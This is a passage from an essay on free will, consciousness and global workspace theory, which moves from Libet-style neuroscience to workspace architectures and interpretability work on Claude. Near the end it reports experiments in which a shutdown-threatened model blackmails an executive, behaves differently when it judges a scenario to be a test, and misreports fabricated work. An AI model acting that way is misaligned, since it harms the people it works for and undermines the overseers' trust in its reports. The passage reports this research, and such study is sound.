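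change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δt + noise

Here Δt is a short time interval, *I* is a constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. The push and the leak balance when *x* is near *I*/*k*, which is somewhat below the threshold for moving. The noise then makes *x* fluctuate until it happens to cross the threshold, and the person moves.

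The gradual rise appears when researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Similarly, if someone averaged a river's level over the weeks before each of its floods, the average would climb steadily towards the flood, because a river is rarely low one day and over its banks the next. That climb wouldn't show that a flood was already on its way two weeks earlier. The level must often have risen in the same way and then fallen again, but those weeks were left out of the average.

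Schurger and his co-authors chose the model's settings to match how long their participants waited before moving. With those settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the potential from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement. They then tested the prediction that, if activity is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. They used a version of Libet's task, called *Libetus interruptus*, in which a click sometimes told the participant to move at once. The fastest third of responses did follow a more negative voltage than the slowest third, and the difference began before the click. The clicks came at random times, so participants could not have been preparing for them. The fast responses also did not cluster late in the trials, which they would have done if readiness simply built up while people waited.

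On this account, the brain commits to a movement only about 150 milliseconds before it begins, when activity crosses the threshold. Participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds beforehand on average, so awareness may not lag behind the decision. Schurger and colleagues say their results offer a possible explanation of the potential but do not prove it. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) found in *Probing for intentions* that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

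Franklin could adapt his model to this by treating the slow rise as a coalition's activation drifting upwards, and the threshold crossing as the coalition's entry into the workspace. No codelet would start work 550 milliseconds before the movement, so there would be no 350-millisecond delay to explain. But he would have to give up the idea that the potential marks a proposal, and only about 150 milliseconds would remain for objections. Schurger and his co-authors compare crossing the threshold to tipping the first domino in a row, where removing a later domino could still stop the fall.

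### Choices with something at stake

Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so they were picking the moment. Uri Maoz and colleagues compared picking with choosing in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). Eighteen people saw the names of two charities at a time and pressed a key for one as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, the charity they selected would get $1,000, while in others each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and the movements were the same in both kinds of block.

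| | $1,000 for the selected charity | $500 for each, whatever they pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 s | 0.99 s |
| Time when they liked both about equally | 2.52 s | 1.00 s |
| Time when they clearly preferred one | 2.13 s | 0.98 s |
| Agreement with their earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| People with a clear downward slope in voltage before responding | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

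The agreement with earlier ratings shows that the participants chose in the first condition and more or less picked in the second. The readiness potential was clear when they picked but absent or much weaker when they chose. Several analyses supported complete absence, and one was inconclusive. A later signal more closely tied to moving a particular hand was the same in both conditions, so the difference does not seem to come from preparing the movement itself.

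Maoz and his colleagues explain this by extending Schurger's model. They suppose that one process tracks how much a person values each option, while another only accumulates noise. The noise determines the decision when nothing is at stake, and the values determine it otherwise. In this model, the readiness potential comes from the noisy process, so it appears only when noise determines the decision. The same brain would then be able both to pick arbitrarily and to choose based on values. IDA has a rough equivalent in the difference between its close and one-sided contests.

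Anyone who wants to use Libet's results against conscious choice, and so against Baars, must now show that they also apply to choices people make for reasons. But the study by Maoz and his co-authors does not support Baars's view. They did not ask when the participants became aware of deciding, and they say that their study is not positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger role in such choices. They also expect other brain activity to precede deliberate choices, because otherwise the mind would have to act on the brain from outside.

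### Stopping without seeing the signal

Libet's veto and IDA's objections both stop an action, and both are supposed to work through consciousness. Experiments on inhibition suggest that stopping does not always require consciousness. In one, described in *Dissociable brain mechanisms underlying the conscious and unconscious control of behavior* (2010), people had to respond as fast as possible to a ring, unless they saw a circle just before it. When the ring followed closely enough, the ring masked the circle, and nobody saw it. The unseen circle still stopped the response on some trials and slowed it on the rest.

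The review *Consciousness and cognitive control* describes similar results with stop signals that arrive after the signal to respond, when the person has already prepared the movement. Invisible stop signals sometimes prevented the movement and otherwise delayed it. People who stopped more efficiently also had a larger brain response to the unseen signal, which might mark the start of inhibition.

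*The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* reports an experiment in which the unseen shapes that meant "go" and "stop" changed from trial to trial, so participants had to keep updating the rule. Unseen stop shapes still made them hold back more often. This counts against the explanation that practice had simply attached "stop" to a particular shape, much as a driver learns to brake at a red light.

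If an unseen signal never enters the workspace, inhibitory control does not require a broadcast. Baars's defenders might reply that the signal works only because the person consciously understood the instructions beforehand. That seems right, but the claim is then only that a broadcast is needed to set up a new rule, which can afterward operate without one. LIDA works a little like this, since a well-learned rule can suppress a proposal before it reaches the global workspace.

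The effects of unseen signals are also narrow. Simon van Gaal and his colleagues found in a 2012 review that unconscious information has local and specific effects, though some reach the prefrontal cortex. An unseen circle can stop a key press that the experimenter has linked to circles. Nobody has shown that it can make a person reconsider whether to take part in the experiment. In IDA, by contrast, any codelet equipped to object to a proposal in the workspace can do so, even on grounds that the programmers never linked to that particular proposal. So the broadcast matters to choice because it can bring many considerations to bear, and an agent could do without it where only one or two count.

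However, this is a problem for Libet's idea of a conscious veto. If unconscious processes can stop a prepared movement, a person's awareness of having stopped is not evidence that the awareness caused her to stop.

### What people say about robots

Many philosophers and scientists assume that free will requires consciousness, and ordinary people seem to agree. Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine robots that look, talk and act like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to judge Sal free and responsible when they read that the robots had experiences, and tended not to when they read that the robots had none.

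Nahmias and colleagues tried to find out which aspects of consciousness matter to judgments of free will. Their first study used answers from 324 students in Georgia, who read about either robots or humans doing things such as shivering in the snow, freeing a dog's paw from a grate, or hesitating between two boxes of cereal. The students rated the robots much lower on free will than the humans, although both behaved identically. It made no difference whether the robots learned from experience or were fully programmed in advance. This is a little surprising, given how much weight philosophers put on where an agent's goals come from.

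In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. The conscious robots got higher ratings for free will, though the difference was barely statistically significant. They did not get higher ratings for moral responsibility. The emotions students attributed to the robots accounted for the whole difference in free-will ratings. Sensations such as hearing music or smelling food did not help explain it. Nahmias and his co-authors see this as tentative support for their view that caring links consciousness to freedom.

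The support is tentative. The participants were all students at one university, and about 70% of them were women. The researchers also never varied the robots' emotions separately from their other experiences, and only measured afterwards what students thought about those emotions. Students might therefore have credited a robot with emotions because they had already decided it was free. The lack of an effect on responsibility also weakens the support, since the theory ties caring to responsibility as closely as to freedom.

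A result that the researchers treat as minor is more relevant to IDA. Students rated the unconscious robots about as highly as the conscious ones on a scale for reasoning and reflection, which included whether the robots could deliberate and whether they acted for reasons as humans do. These answers suggest that people don't think deliberation depends on experience, even if they think free will does. The data are less clear about choice, because the researchers put "can make choices" in the scale for free will, next to statements about being able to do otherwise and being in control, and report only the combined score.

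Surveys like these can show what people mean by "free" or "deliberate", and a philosopher who appeals to common sense needs to get that right. Nahmias and his co-authors also think that anyone who rejects the link with consciousness should explain why most people accept it. One explanation is that, as they say themselves, people have never met an agent that seemed autonomous and responsible without also taking it to be conscious, so people have had no practice at judging these qualities separately from consciousness. A large majority could then be wrong about an agent like IDA, and a survey of their opinions would not reveal the mistake.

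## What tests on language models show

Experiments can show what happens inside an agent, which surveys cannot. A researcher can change one message inside a program and see whether its answer changes as it should. IDA's programmers had little need for such experiments because they had written every codelet. But a language model's abilities come from training, which sets billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what a part of the model does just by reading them.

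Some engineers have built workspaces around language models, much as Franklin's group built one for IDA. Other researchers have found something like a workspace inside a model that nobody designed to have one.

### Workspaces built around a language model

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character keeps its observations, beliefs and plans as English sentences in one long file. When a character has to act, a program ranks the sentences by importance, recency and relevance and passes the highest-ranked to a language model, which writes the next action.

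They think these characters lack a global workspace, partly because every sentence gets into the file without competing. They set four conditions for having one. First, the agent needs modules that work in parallel. Second, the modules' outputs must compete to enter the workspace through a bottleneck, and the workspace's current contents must influence which outputs win. Third, the workspace must process what it holds, for instance by making it more coherent. Fourth, it must broadcast the results to enough of the modules.

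They then sketch a redesign that would meet all four. One module holds perceptions, another beliefs, and a third desires and plans. From time to time, a competition function lets the ten most salient perceptions into the workspace, along with the forty beliefs, desires and plans with the highest scores. The workspace "chooses how the agent should act" based on its contents and sends the outcome back to the other modules, which record the action and revise the agent's plans.

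In this agent, the competition determines which facts the language model considers when it chooses an action. In IDA, whole job offers compete, and fading activation can decide between them. The redesign avoids that problem, but it can still leave out relevant facts. If the fact that a sailor's father is dying ranked 41st, it would have no influence on where she was sent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a workspace needs no size limit, since a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would surely still be conscious. A larger workspace would improve deliberation because it would leave out fewer relevant facts.

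Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, gives the job of selecting to a separate agent. The system runs in rounds, and a different language-model agent handles each step:

1. The Attention Agent searches long-term memory for anything relevant.
2. The Generator writes several candidate thoughts.
3. The Critic gives each candidate a score from −5 to +5 and adds written comments.
4. The Meta Agent picks one candidate, and either has the system reply to the user or starts another round.

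The system broadcasts a shared state to all these agents. This state contains recent thoughts, new input, retrieved memories and a fixed description of the agent's character. The winning thought joins it for the next round.

By design, Shang's Meta Agent reads the Critic's scores and comments as context and can pick a candidate other than the one with the highest score. IDA has no such step, since its timekeeper never assesses a proposal. But Shang's design does not guarantee that the Meta Agent responds to the comments. It might favour the first candidate on the list whatever the Critic wrote, and the only way to find out would be to change the comments and see whether its picks change.

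The system also adjusts its own randomness. When its recent thoughts become too alike, it raises the Generator's temperature, the setting that determines how readily a language model takes less probable tokens:

temperature = base + α × e^(−βH)

Here *H* measures how varied the thoughts are, α is the largest possible increase in temperature, and β determines how fast that increase shrinks as the thoughts become more varied. With a base temperature of 0.7, an α of 0.6 and a β of 2, the temperature would be 1.3 when *H* is 0 and about 0.78 when *H* is 1. The Critic runs with almost no randomness. The arrangement resembles Dennett's two-stage model, in which chance helps supply the candidates and a steadier process evaluates them.

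A system can also contain workspaces without using one to make its final selection. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for meeting people. Each user has a "digital twin", a language-model agent that talks to other users' twins and whose design includes modules based on global workspace theory. To recommend people to a user, the platform first scores about 200 candidates on personality, interests and similar features. The user's twin then has a short conversation with the twin of each of the top twenty. The final score weights the first score at 0.7 and the conversation at 0.3.

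A twin's broadcasts to its own modules can therefore affect the recommendation only through the conversation. The user chooses from a shortlist of five, selected by a weighted sum of the first score and the conversation score. If all the scores run from 0 to 1, a candidate with a first score of 0.8 and a conversation score of 0.5 gets 0.71, while a candidate with 0.6 and 0.9 gets only 0.69 despite a much better conversation.

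### Ignoring, relaying and recombining

In all these designs, a module could receive a broadcast and make no use of it. Suppose one module of a network stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. The network correctly answers a question about where the football is, but fails when researchers cut the connection between the modules. The first module may have sent the holder's name, which the second used to look up that person's location. Or the first may have sent the finished answer, which the second merely passed on. Cutting the connection has the same effect in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

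*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a test that can tell them apart. In one case, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The test runs the network on the first case, but replaces the first module's message with the one that module sent in the second.

| What the second module does with the swapped message | Answer |
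|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the answer from the other case | Kitchen |
| Recombines it with its own records, which place Bill in the hospital | Hospital |

"Hospital" is revealing because it is wrong in both original cases. To produce it, the network has to combine the holder from one case with the locations from the other. He and Wu first tried the test on small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and the test classified all 4,096 cases correctly.

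They then applied it to a small language model of their own design, with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. In each of four rounds, every module writes a message, and the network broadcasts a weighted blend of the messages to all four modules. Four trained versions of the model answered 98% of new questions that needed both kinds of fact. After the swap, they gave the "hospital" kind of answer in 97.2% of cases, relayed in 1.0% and kept the original answer in 0.7%. Without the swap, they gave the "hospital" kind of answer in 0.4% of cases.

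He and Wu also found that the broadcast message affects the output by changing what the second module looks up. Before answering, this module sends a query to its own memory. When they kept the swapped message but restored the original query, the original output came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and inserted only the query produced by the swapped one, the output matched that of the full swap, again in 2,047 cases.

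Other models with a workspace used it quite differently.

| Model | Without the broadcast | With a message from another case |
|---|---|---|
| Four main models | Lost 69 to 78 percentage points on questions needing both kinds of fact | Recombined in 97.2% of cases |
| Model trained to relay | Failed | Relayed in 511 of 512 cases |
| Same design, different training data | Failed | Recombined in all 512 cases |
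| Two models in which one module reads every fact | Still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly | Did not change any of 2,048 answers |

The two models in the middle rows have the same architecture, and each answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly. They differ because He and Wu scrambled the second module's records while training the first model, so that only the first module could work out the answer. The models in the last row have a competition and a broadcast, but one module can find every fact itself, and the rest of the machinery does almost nothing. So a diagram of an agent's architecture is not enough to establish that the broadcast contributes to the agent's behavior.

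The competition mattered less than the broadcast. In some versions, He and Wu fixed the weights so that every module's message counted equally, and the receiving modules still recombined the messages. Critics who object that the strongest candidate simply wins are therefore objecting to the competition, which the broadcast can work without, at least when the network is small enough to blend all the messages.

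The fourth condition on the checklist for deliberation is that what a system does must depend on its evaluations. Reading the code shows whether IDA meets this condition, and swapping a message helps to test whether a trained network does. Suppose one module of an agent works out what matters most to a sailor, and another holds the list of vacancies. For one sailor the message from the first module is "low moving costs", and the vacancy with the lowest moving costs is in Norfolk. For another sailor the message was "an early start", and the agent offered her Pearl Harbor. If somebody swaps the second message into the first sailor's case, an agent that is unaffected by the message will still offer Norfolk, and one that only repeats the offer that went with the message will offer Pearl Harbor. An agent that applies the new reason to the first sailor's vacancies will offer whichever starts first,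 perhaps San Diego.

An agent could pass this test without deliberating. The football network looks up a fact without comparing options or evaluating anything, and its world contains only four objects, four people and four places. When He and Wu tried a version of the swap on an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they made it at a point where the model generates a name that it later looks up in a table of codes. Recombined answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128, a clear but much weaker effect.

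### A workspace that nobody designed

Large commercial models have no component labelled "workspace", but researchers at Anthropic looked for one in the company's language model, Claude (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In people, the usual sign that information is conscious is that they can report it, so the researchers searched for whatever Claude could put into words.

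A language model processes each token through a series of layers. At each layer its state is a long list of numbers, which later layers read and add to. For every layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the state would alter the model's final state, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in the final state ÷ change in this layer's state)

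J is a table of such ratios, called a Jacobian. The researchers can use it to calculate a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the state in the "France" direction makes the model more likely to output "France" now or later. A change might lead to "France" in one text because of some peculiarity of that text. Averaging over a thousand texts mostly cancels out such peculiarities, leaving a general tendency to output the word.

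The J-space consists of the states formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's state. It holds meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, after which the model is preparing its next token.

The researchers can also swap one concept for another. If a state contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the swap leaves one of "spider" and five of "ant" and changes nothing else. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap it answers 6, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider or an ant. Across fifty such puzzles with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most.

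Their most informative experiment used passages in Spanish. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
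| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences changed with the swap on essentially every trial, while its writing and its detection of the inserted sentence hardly changed. Yet the name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task. So finding a concept there does not show that the model is using it, just as a broadcast in He and Wu's networks did not show that any module was using what was broadcast. Claude's fluent Spanish depends on information about the language held outside the J-space.

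There is also some evidence of broadcasting. Parts of the model called attention heads carry information from one token to later ones. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that best relay J-space content, the rate at which the model correctly reported a concept they had planted fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate.

A broadcast should also let many processes use the same content. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps worked best for countries. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. They never worked for numbers at normal strength. The model may handle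 small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may use the wrong directions for them.

One of the paper's examples is closer to a choice. The researchers showed the model a series of earlier choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last result had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. After a happy result, the J-space contained words such as "repeat", and the model answered A. After a sad one, it contained "switch", and the model answered B. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two prompts, both answers flipped.

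In this example, changing the reason changed the strategy in the J-space, and changing the strategy changed the answer. The model therefore has some of what it takes to choose for a reason. But the prompt supplied both options, and following the rule "stay if happy, switch if sad" hardly takes deliberation. By the end of the prompt, only the strategy that fitted the result was strongly present in the J-space, so any competition between the two was not visible there. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not worked out what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The competition, which is the best-documented part of the process in IDA, is the least understood part in Claude.

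### Naming France and avoiding it

IDA holds back a job offer when an objection reaches the workspace. The researchers tested whether Claude likewise depends on its J-space to hold back an answer. They gave it sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They then asked Claude to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did *not* describe. They used 63 items on which Claude normally succeeded at both tasks, and removed the implied concept from either the early or the late part of the J-space's range of layers.

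| Where they removed "France" | When the model should name France | When it should avoid France |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Almost no effect | About five times as likely to say "France" by mistake |
| Late layers | Less likely to say "France" | Less likely to say "France" |

The late layers seem to carry the intention to say a word, so removing the word there makes the model less likely to say it, whether the task is to name it or to avoid it. The model can name France without "France" being present in the early layers, but it needs the concept there to avoid saying the word. Suppressing a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model does not explain the result. However, the initial error rate was low because the researchers kept only items on which the model had at most a 15% chance of making a mistake.

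Psychologists use a similar test on people, because people can produce a word they have seen unconsciously but have trouble deliberately avoiding it. The result also fits experiments with unseen stop signals, which suggest that an agent needs the broadcast more for a new rule than for a practised one. Claude has no habit of avoiding the word "France", and the rule applies only to this prompt.

It is less clear that the J-space itself stops the model from naming the implied country. The model has to know which country to avoid naming, so removing "France" may take away that information rather than the ability to hold back. Either way, what the model says depends on whether the right content is available early enough, as expected if the J-space works like a workspace.

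### How close it comes to a human workspace

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They are not neutral judges, since the research supports a theory they have defended for decades. They also discussed the research with Anthropic's team while it was in progress, and the avoidance test came out of those discussions.

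Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine needs global availability, the ability to select information and use it flexibly, and self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about itself and reason with it. They think the J-space provides the first and shows early signs of the second. For example, when Claude fails to suppress a thought as instructed, "damn" appears in its J-space. They conclude that Claude has many of the features that would point to some degree of consciousness, if consciousness is a matter of how a system processes information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle about it to disappear once scientists understand the processing well enough.

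They also describe several limits, three of which affect whether the model could deliberate or choose. The first concerns ignition, the sudden takeover of the workspace by one content. Their first draft said that nobody had shown this in Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by taking sentences about visiting a country and replacing the country's name with a numerical mixture of two names. In the early layers, the model's state varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the state corresponded to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the mixture passed a certain point.

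This resembles ignition, but the rest of the model's state became almost as all-or-nothing as the J-space did. The change may therefore be a general feature of those layers rather than a competition for entry to a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache still list ignition as something that "remains to be fully demonstrated".

The J-space has limited capacity. It can hold about 25 directions at once, but many of them may belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the model had to both think about citrus fruits and solve a small sum while copying out a sentence, the answer reached the top ranks of the J-space in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it had only the sum.

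The second limit is the lack of recurrence. In the brain, activity loops back through the same circuits, which lets a person keep a thought going for as long as she needs it. In a standard language model, information passes through the layers once for each token, which leaves room for several steps. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. But the number of layers is fixed. A person who finds an objection to her first option can start again as often as she likes, and IDA's codelets can exchange proposals over many cycles. A language model that needs more steps than its layers allow has to write something down and read it back. Gurnee's and Dehaene's teams both suggest that this partly makes up for the missing loops.

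The third limit concerns the self. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that Claude has any sense of continuing over time, because it has no body that could give it pleasure or pain and conversations do not change its parameters. Bratman's account of intention suggests that this matters to choice because a decision normally commits a person to something later. A model that keeps no record of a conversation cannot be held to what it decided there. Engineers can partly fix this by giving the model a file of memories, as Park and colleagues did for the characters in Smallville.

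The J-space also exists before the model has anything like a point of view. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to behave as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space after the first stage, when it mostly tracked what was needed to predict the text. In one example, a user mentions taking a dangerous amount of a medicine without seeming to realise the danger. After the first stage, "dangerous" appears in the J-space only once the model starts to reply, but after the second it appears while the model is still reading the message. A system can therefore do much of what a workspace does without there being an agent that the workspace belongs to. For those who think a choice needs an agent behind it, this raises the question of what the second stage adds.

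### Before the answer is written

Before they answer, many language models write out reasoning that looks like deliberation. If a model's answer were already fixed when it began to write, the reasoning would only justify that answer. Such a model would not meet the checklist's requirement that evaluations can change as the system considers more.

Some answers exist before the model writes them. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in its J-space, and when they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude named rugby. They also gave it the first line of a couplet, "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-space already contained "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned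 rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

Settling on something early is compatible with choosing it. A commuter may decide on the covered exit while still on the train and explain her reasons later. Thinking of a sport is probably closer to picking than to choosing, since nothing favoured soccer, whereas "fight" at least had to rhyme with "night". In both cases the content was in place early but still open to change, because when the researchers replaced it, the model used the replacement.

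For harder problems, the written steps seem to help produce the answer. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest contents of the J-space while Claude solved school-level mathematics problems. Its performance fell much more when it had to answer directly than when it wrote out its steps. If the steps had merely displayed an answer already worked out in the J-space, removing those contents should have reduced performance by a similar amount in both conditions. They think writing lets the model put on the page what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

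In another of their experiments, Claude played an e-mail assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Claude had written anything, its J-space contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the concepts related to the scenario being artificial, the share of runs in which Claude's written reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

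What the model registered while reading therefore influenced both its reasoning and its action. But it did not fix the action in advance, at least in the altered model. With the same prompt and the same concepts removed, that model blackmailed the executive in some runs but refused in most, arguing that blackmail is wrong regardless of its own situation. The difference between runs arose after the model began to write.

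That could have been the content of the reasoning, or chance in the sampling of a few early words, with the rest written to fit. Keshet would suspect chance. Researchers could test this by replacing one step of the written reasoning with a step from another run, as He and Wu replaced a message. If the model then acted on the new step in a way that suited its own situation, the reasoning would be affecting the result rather than accompanying one that chance had already settled.

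A model's account of how it reached an answer cannot settle the matter, any more than a person's can. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the same Anthropic group, in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

Training can make a model's account of its reasons match its actions more closely. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted unfinished tasks with a request to reflect and trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to answer with ethical reflections. They then tested it without interruptions or requests to reflect. In one test, the model had to write a progress report as an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07.

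After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the model's J-space while it read the task. When the researchers removed 176 such concepts, the score rose back to 0.22, while removing them from the untrained model made no difference. In a second test, the model was given a hidden instruction to deceive a user. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the concepts raised it only to 0.23, so part of the improvement in that test must have come from something other than these concepts.

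This bears on Keshet's complaint about models that contradict themselves on keeping promises. In the first test, the concepts the model had learned to use to explain itself also made its report more honest. Its developers had trained those concepts into it. The model did not adopt them by considering whether it should be honest, and it did not write out a case for honesty first.
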